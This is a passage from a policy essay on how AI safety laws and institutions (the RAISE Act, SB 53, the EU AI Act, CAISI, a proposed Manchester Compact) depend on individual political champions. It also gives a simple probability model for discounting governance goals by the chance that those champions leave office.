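Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. How much the campaign against him contributed is unclear. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that his supporters outspent Leading the Future by well over two to one and that the attacks may have raised his profile. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. He had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor.

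The RAISE Act was already law by then, so beating its sponsor could not repeal it. The campaign made more sense as a warning to other politicians, which is how Bores described it. Bores is the only candidate Leading the Future has opposed, and Transformer compares its approach with that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. When many people know a bill by one sponsor's name, its opponents can make an example of that person in a single election, which is much easier than persuading a whole legislature to change its mind.

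If a sponsor's defeat deters other legislators, that sponsor becomes harder to replace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five legislators each have an independent 20% chance of sponsoring an AI safety bill next year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If Bores's defeat halves each legislator's chance, the chance of at least one sponsor falls to 41%, even though the group has spent nothing against any of the five.

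There is little sign yet that the warning worked. Wiener won his seat five months later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lasher himself promised on election night not to take his cues from the AI companies. But legislators who quietly dropped a bill would leave no record, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it looks.

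Champions can protect a measure by sharing credit for it, because opponents would then have to defeat several people. Gounardes was as responsible for the RAISE Act as Bores but drew far less attention. But a politician who wants to use a law to run for higher office has a reason to keep the credit, and Bores put AI safety at the centre of his campaign. He is still in the Assembly, but his term ends on 31 December, the day before the act takes effect.

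### The EU AI Act without Breton and Tudorache

Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, promoted the AI Act within the European Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, negotiated it for the European Parliament with Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Benifei had kept his seat in that June's elections, but Tudorache had not stood. Breton resigned on 16 September after falling out with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

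The Act's first duties nevertheless took effect on schedule. Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties on developers of general-purpose models from that August. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a companion proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner who had proposed it, had left office at the end of 2024, though Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, still wanted it. Reynders's exit may not have caused the withdrawal, since the proposal was also less popular with governments than the Act. Still, the Commission could drop an unadopted proposal far more easily than a law.

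The largest part of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their providers were due to become subject to rules on testing, documentation and human oversight from August 2026. A Commission spokesman ruled out any delay in July 2025, but in November the Commission proposed one, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet appointed enforcers. Large European companies and the American government had also been pressing for weaker rules.

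The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. These delays weakened the law, but the same package also strengthened it by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

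Had Breton still been a commissioner, he would more plausibly have shortened the delay than stopped it. He might have made it harder to pass, because only the Commission can propose an amendment to an EU law, and he would have had good reason to object after staking his reputation on the Act. But the standards would have been just as late, von der Leyen wanted simpler rules for business, and Benifei's presence in Parliament didn't prevent the delay.

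The deadline still gave the Act some protection, because the high-risk duties would have applied automatically on 2 August if Parliament and the member states had not agreed to delay them. Supporters of a delay had to assemble majorities before then, and the Omnibus took effect six days before the deadline. By contrast, a company can miss a voluntary deadline without anyone's agreement, as xAI did with its safety framework in 2025.

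The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a date the Omnibus did not postpone. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Act allows these steps but does not require them, a commissioner who wants to avoid a trade dispute with Washington can use the powers sparingly without any change to the law.

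### Federal attempts to override the states

American state laws also face the risk of pre-emption, in which a valid federal law overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) trace the attempts so far.

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
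|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Block state AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Create a Justice Department task force to sue states, and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | In force, with the task force now part of a larger body |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Ask Congress for a light national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
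| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Freeze state laws on AI for three years | Its two sponsors introduced a different bill in July |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, July 2026 | Treat state laws as void where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One sponsor is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand |

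Trump issued the executive order while David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan were advising him, but the task force has continued since both men left those jobs. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October merged it into a Super Intelligence Task Force that will coordinate the department's AI lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A deregulatory agenda, like a safety agenda, can evidently acquire its own staff and routines.

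An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. By the end of November, no court had ruled for the White House on this. The administration's pressure has worked better on bills and laws not yet in effect. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia has since won a Senate seat with 69.5% of the primary vote against a sitting senator. He plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

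Colorado shows that pressure can also change a statute. Its 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on high-risk systems, and legislators postponed it once before it could take effect. xAI and the Justice Department then sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. Polis had voiced doubts about the original when he signed it, so he was already somewhat open to changing it when the lawsuits came.

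Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argues for a single national standard because conflicting state rules are hardest on small companies. This is a reasonable objection to the hundreds of state AI bills introduced each year. It is much weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

The campaign to pre-empt state laws now also depends on a few sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the three-year freeze on state laws described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act that followed it. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed turning the Act's limit on state laws into a minimum standard, which would let states keep any rule that protected people more than the federal one. Obernolte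 has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

A Democratic House is unlikely to pass the freeze that Trump's advisers wanted, and Trump could veto Trahan's version, so Congress will probably pass neither for now. That favours California and New York, whose laws remain in force unless someone acts against them. From January, Wiener will also have a vote in Congress on any bill that would override his own law, SB 53, so the law will not entirely lose his support when he leaves Sacramento.

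### When a law still needs somebody

Becoming law has so far protected these measures from outright repeal and forced opponents to win votes or lawsuits to change them, but it has not secured their funding. For example, SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but that part of the law operates only if the legislature funds it. Someone has to request the money in each budget, in competition with schools and hospitals.

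Enforcement depends even more on individuals. Fines of up to $1 million under SB 53 matter only if California's attorney general decides to seek them, and the European Commission must likewise decide to use its powers. A law's supporters should therefore care who holds the enforcing office at least as much as whether its original sponsor is still involved.

The RAISE Act and SB 53 have few of the organised defenders that Patashnik considers important. The large developers have some interest in keeping rules they already comply with, especially if the alternative is a stricter law or a different one in each state, but they are unlikely to fight an amendment that loosens them.

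All these laws were weakened or delayed before the affected provisions took effect. Newsom and Hochul got their concessions before they signed, Colorado rewrote its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties days before they were due. At that stage, companies that have not yet spent money on compliance gain the most from a delay, and nobody has seen the law work. A sponsor is probably most useful between the vote and the first day of enforcement, which is when Breton and Tudorache left. The next such period in Europe runs until December 2027, and a second postponement could be proposed before then.

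## How to discount a goal that depends on a champion

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores will have left their state legislatures by early January, and Thierry Breton left the European Commission weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Anyone who had built a plan around one of them would have wanted to know in advance how much to discount it for the chance that he would leave. Two planning methods from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, come close to providing that estimate, but neither produces a figure.

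### Existing methods

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from current trends had become unreliable. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts from what a plan takes for granted. The planner lists the important assumptions, those whose failure would force a significant change of plan, and works out which of them could fail within the planning period. An assumption that is safe for one year may not be safe for ten. The planner then looks for signposts, events that show an assumption is weakening, and plans shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

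A later book with the same title, Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a restaurant dinner. If the plan is to eat with one particular person, that person's availability is "load-bearing", because the plan fails without it. The assumption that the person will be available is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday but vulnerable for a first date. Relying on a prime minister who took up AI safety only this autumn is closer to relying on a first date.

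Andy Burnham's planned Manchester Compact on AI safety, for example, depends on him still being prime minister and still being interested in November 2027. Obvious signposts would be a leadership challenge or his handing over the chair of the AI committee. Regular briefings from AISI are a shaping action. Briefing his likely successors now, including those in other parties, would be a hedge.

The method is most useful for finding assumptions that nobody has written down. Dewar recalls suggesting in late 2000 to a manufacturer's head of planning, who was taken aback, that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. But the method only sorts assumptions into more and less vulnerable ones. Dewar and colleagues also concede that its results are only as good as its users' judgement, and that nothing done in the short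 term can prove it works.

Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed Robust Decision Making, which tests a policy against many possible futures instead of the most likely one. Its purpose is to improve decisions rather than predictions, according to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025). Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. In an early application, analysts compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, both, and neither across 1,611 futures. For each future, they calculated every option's regret, which is how far it fell short of the best option. Combining taxes and subsidies kept regret low across a wide range of futures.

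This approach suits AI policy well, but the model includes only the uncertainties that somebody puts into it. A fragile goal can therefore look robust because nobody varied who is in office.

At least one large survey comparing goals in AI governance also seems to have left out how much each goal depends on particular people in office. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 replied. The think tank's summary lists five subjects: respondents' overall plan for managing advanced AI, their views on funding each of 53 goals, other goals they would suggest, the risk of existential catastrophe, and when they expected transformative AI. Respondents may still have considered a goal's dependence on particular people when they rated it.

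The timing of the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* partly explains the omission. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy, one of its researchers regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed. Sunak became prime minister during the survey period, and no government had an AI safety institute yet.

### The discount for a measure already in place

For a measure that exists and works today, three quantities are enough for a rough discount:

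- h is the yearly hazard rate of the champion's exit.
- T is the number of years until the measure must work, for instance when a developer is about to release a much more dangerous model.
- q is the chance that the measure still works at that point if the champion has left.

Assume that the hazard is constant, that the measure keeps working while the champion stays, and that the exit settles its fate once. The champion is still in post after T years with probability e^(−hT), and in that case the measure works. With probability 1 − e^(−hT) the champion has gone, and the measure works with probability q. Adding the two gives

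P = e^(−hT) + q(1 − e^(−hT)) = q + (1 − q)e^(−hT).

The discount is the remainder:

1 − P = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−hT)).

Here 1 − q is the measure's champion dependence, and 1 − e^(−hT) is the chance that the champion leaves early enough to affect the measure. A measure needs a large discount only if both are large.

The inputs in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates for any real champion.

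| h | T | q | Chance that the measure works at T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 years | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 3 years | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 1 year | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 1 year | 0.8 | 0.93 |

A hazard of 0.4 means a 33% chance of leaving within a year and a 70% chance within three. This is a little higher than the hazard for democratic leaders, which is 0.31, or 27% turnover a year.

The discount is smaller over a short horizon because the champion has less time to leave. When hT is small, the discount is roughly (1 − q)hT, so halving the time nearly halves the discount. Over a very long horizon, the champion is almost certain to leave, so P falls towards q. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year should worry much less about losing a prime minister than someone who expects it in ten years.

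Planners rarely know the horizon T, and using its average in the formula makes the discount too large. Suppose T is equally likely to be one year or five, with h = 0.4 and q = 0.3. Calculating P for each horizon and averaging the results gives 0.58, whereas using the average horizon of three years gives 0.51. A robustness analysis should therefore calculate P separately for each future.

A champion's exit shortly before T may do no harm, because undoing a measure takes time. If a successor needs L years to undo it, only exits in the first T − L years count. With L = 1, the 0.51 in the table rises to 0.61. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order within hours, so L was practically zero. Repealing a finished agency rule could easily take a year or more.

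The formula can also overestimate a goal's chances. Measures sometimes fail while their champion is still in office, and a second successor may abolish what the first one kept, as happened to Britain's technology department. q should therefore be lower over long horizons.

### Goals not yet adopted, and measures that change purpose

A goal that nobody has adopted can fail earlier, because the champion may leave before the decision. Let A be the years until that decision, a the chance of adoption if someone is pushing for it, and r the goal's replaceability. Then

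P = a · [e^(−hA) + r(1 − e^(−hA))] · [q + (1 − q)e^(−h(T − A))].

The first bracket is the chance that the champion or a substitute is there for the decision. The second is the earlier formula, with time measured from adoption. This assumes that a substitute would be as effective as the original champion and leave at the same rate, which is probably optimistic.

For a decision one year away, with a = 0.6, r = 0.2, and the same h, T and q as in the first row of the table, the chance of success would be 60% if the champion were certain to stay. Allowing for exits reduces it to 27%. Raising r to 0.7, perhaps by recruiting a co-sponsor from another party, increases it to 33%. The gain is limited because the measure still has to survive after adoption.

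A redirected body has neither fully succeeded nor fully failed, so redirection needs a different change to the formula. The planner can assign a value to each outcome after an exit, with 1 for a measure that works as intended and 0 for one that has ended, and replace q with the probability-weighted average. Suppose a measure has a 30% chance of continuing, a 30% chance of redirection and a 40% chance of ending. If the redirected version is worth half the original, the average is 0.45, and the expected value with h = 0.4 and T = 3 is 0.62. If the redirected version is harmful and has a value of −0.5, the average falls to 0.15 and the expected value to 0.41.

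The average can even be negative, as with a licensing authority that a successor would probably use against companies he dislikes. The planner should then prefer a measure that lapses when its champion leaves, and could ask for an expiry date.

### Champions who leave together

Having several champions protects a measure much less if one event would remove them all. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members alongside Clayton. If Clayton resigned, either of them could keep the work going. But all three belong to one president's team, so having three champions offers little protection against the next change of party.

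To allow for this, split the hazard into a shared part, c, and a part specific to each person, i. If any one of n champions is enough to protect the measure, the chance that at least one remains is

e^(−cT) · [1 − (1 − e^(−iT))ⁿ].

With invented values of c = 0.2, i = 0.3 and T = 2, one champion has a 37% chance of remaining, and the chance that at least one of three remains is 61%. Treating their exits as independent would give 75%, which is too high because the shared risk alone limits the chance to 67%. Beyond the first few allies, a champion from another party or a permanent civil servant adds more than another cabinet member. A measure that needs all of its champions, such as an agreement between two presidents, is less likely to survive with each additional champion it needs.

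Shared risks also make it easy to count the same election twice. The 27% base rate already includes elections, so a planner who uses it shouldn't subtract more because one is due. Using scenarios can hide the same mistake. Suppose an election is the only thing that could remove a champion, who has a 60% chance of winning it, and q is 0.3. The measure's chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. If a planner splits the forecast into a future where the champion wins and one where he loses, but uses 72% for the winning future, the total falls to 55%. That is too low because the 72% already includes the risk that he loses.

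The opposite mistake is to treat several goals as separate risks when they depend on the same person. A funder who backs five projects that all need Burnham could lose them all in a single party contest.

### Estimating h and q from public facts

Most of what a planner needs is public, though turning it into numbers takes judgement.

| Public fact to look for | How it should change the estimate |
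|---|---|
| The next election, term limit or likely party contest | Raises h around that date; a known date deserves its own probability |
| How long earlier holders of the post lasted | Gives a starting value for h; ignore anyone appointed as a stopgap |
| Whether the champion still chairs the meetings and asks for briefings | If not, treat h as higher even if the job looks safe |
| Whether the champion would keep the decision-maker's ear after resigning | Lowers the effective h, mainly for blocking a policy |
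| Legal footing, and how long a repeal would take | Firmer footing raises q and lengthens L |
| Money already allocated for years after the likely exit | Raises q |
| Defenders outside the champion's own circle | Raise q |
| The likely successor's record and backers | Can move q a long way in either direction |
| Earlier exits that the measure survived | Raise q, but only if a successor had reason to end it |
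| People outside government whose consent it needs | Lower q, since they can leave or change their minds too |
| Whether the body still publishes, and whether officials act on its findings | Separates a body that continues from one that is only still open |

Money promised during a scare is weaker evidence of lasting support than the same sum promised in a quiet year. Ministers announced AISI's extra £120 million two days after companies and governments around the world shut down websites to protect them from a newly discovered software flaw, according to The Straits Times.

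Supporters whom a minister finds for an initiative can continue to defend it after the minister leaves. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham abolished her department three months later, but he has since offered AISI's expertise to other countries himself, according to 10 Downing Street. That foreign demand should raise q a little, although other governments don't decide how Britain spends its budget.

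AISI also needs the consent of American developers and, lately, of the White House. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An estimate of q based only on British politics would therefore be too high.

### A pledge, an institute and a statute

The next table applies the checklist to three measures, each of which must work by the end of 2028. All the numbers are rough guesses, and someone who knows the cases well could reasonably change any of them.

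| | Manchester Compact | CAISI's testing | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "works" means | Independent experts check developers' safety work because of the Compact | CAISI tests frontier models and officials use the results | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents as the law requires |
| Champion | Andy Burnham | Michael Kratsios, loosely | Scott Wiener |
| h | 0.3 | 0.4 | Exit is certain in January |
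| q, or average value after exit | 0.2 | 0.56 of its present value | 0.68 |
| Result | 9% to 34% | 0.38 of a fully working centre | 0.68 of the law working as written |

The Compact doesn't exist yet. 10 Downing Street describes four guardrails, covering human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the public's confidence that AI does good. The table uses an assumed 50% chance that G20 leaders adopt something like this a year from now. It sets replaceability at 0.5 because Britain would still host the G20 if Burnham fell. Accounting for the risk that he falls lowers the chance of adoption to 44%.

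After the summit, q is low because the pledge would probably be voluntary and another country will take over the G20 in 2028. The formula gives 34% if Burnham can keep pressing governments and companies from London, and 9% if his influence over the G20 ends with Britain's presidency, which would in effect end his role as the Compact's champion even while he remains prime minister. The lower end of that range seems more realistic, given what happened to the Seoul commitments when the summits moved to France.

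For CAISI, the first problem is deciding whose departure matters. Its last two directors served about three months in total, which implies a hazard rate of around eight departures a year. At that rate, almost no director would last twelve months. Yet the testing continued, so the centre evidently doesn't need a long-serving director.

Kratsios, the president's science adviser, is a better candidate because he shares control of the centre. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that he also told Congress that putting CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's AI agenda. But he wanted it to concentrate on standards, so it could move away from testing even while he stays. The 0.56 in the table is CAISI's expected value after he leaves, assuming a 40% chance that it carries on as now (worth 1), a 30% chance that it is redirected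 to standards work (worth 0.4), a 20% chance that it loses its resources (worth 0.2) and a 10% chance that it closes (worth 0).

CAISI's present weakness matters more than his possible departure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued that the centre had been sidelined, though it was not under threat. Its staff tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked it, but their findings seem to have had little influence on that decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for recent models credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

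ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. CAISI still runs tests, but it no longer publishes and cannot make anyone act. Its current value in the table is therefore half that of a fully working centre. The risk of losing Kratsios lowers that value by only another 0.12.

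With SB 53 the champion's exit is certain, so h and T drop out and only the value after exit matters. The guess of 0.68 is an 85% chance that the law is still in force times a value of 0.8 if it is, which is below 1 because enforcement depends on the attorney general. Congress is the main threat to the law. The freeze on state laws in June's House draft would have spared laws of general applicability and rules on models already deployed, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. SB 53's duties are therefore much more exposed than the general laws that California is using to sue OpenAI.

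### Objections to discounting

There is too little data to estimate h and q reliably, because AI initiatives are young and hardly any successors have tried to abolish one. But making no allowance for an exit amounts to setting h at 0 or q at 1, so it is better to use ranges. In the three-year example with q at 0.3, the result falls from 68% to 42% as h rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With h at 0.4, the result rises from 37% to 79% as q rises from 0.1 to 0.7. It is usually worth spending more time on q, although q is harder to estimate.

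Often the decision doesn't need a precise figure either. Suppose a bold goal is worth 100 if it works, with T = 3 and q = 0.3, and a safer one is worth 40 whoever is in office. The bold goal has the higher expected value unless h exceeds 0.65, which means a 48% chance each year that the champion leaves. The planner then only has to judge whether the champion's risk of leaving is that high. Looking for the conditions that would change the choice is the central idea of Robust Decision Making.

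The same example eases much of the worry that discounting favours bland goals. At h = 0.4 the bold goal is still worth 51, against 40 for the safer one. The bold goal also does better on regret. If the champion leaves, it is worth 30 on average, 10 less than the safer goal, but if the champion stays, the safer goal falls short by 60. Discounting produces bland plans only when planners rank goals by their chance of success without considering how much good each would do.

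That mistake is easy to make because a chance of success looks more objective than a judgement about value. Goals that threaten nobody also tend to have a high q, since successors have no reason to attack them. If every goal on a list has a high q, the planner may have become too cautious in choosing them.

A stronger objection is that the scarcity of champions can make work on their goals more valuable. The discount applies to a goal's total chance of success, but someone deciding where to work needs to know how much the work would change that chance. Suppose a year of effort while a champion is in office raises a measure's chance of adoption from 20% to 60%, and the measure, once adopted, has a 51% chance of lasting until it is needed. The effort then adds about 20 percentage points to the chance that the measure is in place when needed. The same effort might raise an uncontroversial measure's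 chance of adoption from 80% to 85%, which would add only about five points even if that measure had a 95% chance of lasting.

This objection is right that if a champion is likely to leave soon, work that needs that person should come first, and research that could be done under any government can wait. It doesn't show that other plans can safely depend on the goal. It can also mislead if every organisation reaches the same conclusion at once, because a minister has limited time and the tenth group to ask for a meeting will probably change much less than the first.

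### Using the champion's time to give a measure firmer footing

A champion who is still in office can often raise q, which the discount treats as fixed. Each extra 0.1 on q adds 0.1 × (1 − e^(−hT)) to the measure's chance. With h = 0.4, that is seven percentage points over three years and about three over one year. Lowering h is usually harder, since a policy group can do very little to keep a prime minister in office. In the three-year example, where q is 0.3, halving h to 0.2 would raise the chance only from 51% to 68%, whereas raising q to 0.8 would bring it to 86%.

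The people whose votes are needed to make a measure more durable will ask for concessions. If a statute would raise q from 0.3 to 0.8, the formula's result over three years rises from 0.51 to 0.86. Since 0.51 is 59% of 0.86, a champion could give up at most about 41% of the measure's value before the statute stopped being worthwhile. Over one year, the limit is only about 18%. A champion who expects the measure to matter very soon should therefore be much less willing to weaken it to get a statute, and may do better to get an imperfect version working this month.

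One example of such a bargain involves CAISI. Jay Obernolte has argued that it would be unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, and the June draft he co-wrote would have put the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. But the draft also included a freeze on state laws, so someone who valued both SB 53 and federal testing would have had to weigh a higher q for federal testing against a lower q for SB 53.

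Other bills would separately give CAISI a legal basis. A House committee advanced one by Obernolte in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced another in the Senate in February. Because the bills have sponsors in both parties and both chambers, a lost champion would be far easier to replace than CAISI's own leaders have been. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again, so its supporters will most need the sponsors' time in the first months of 2027.
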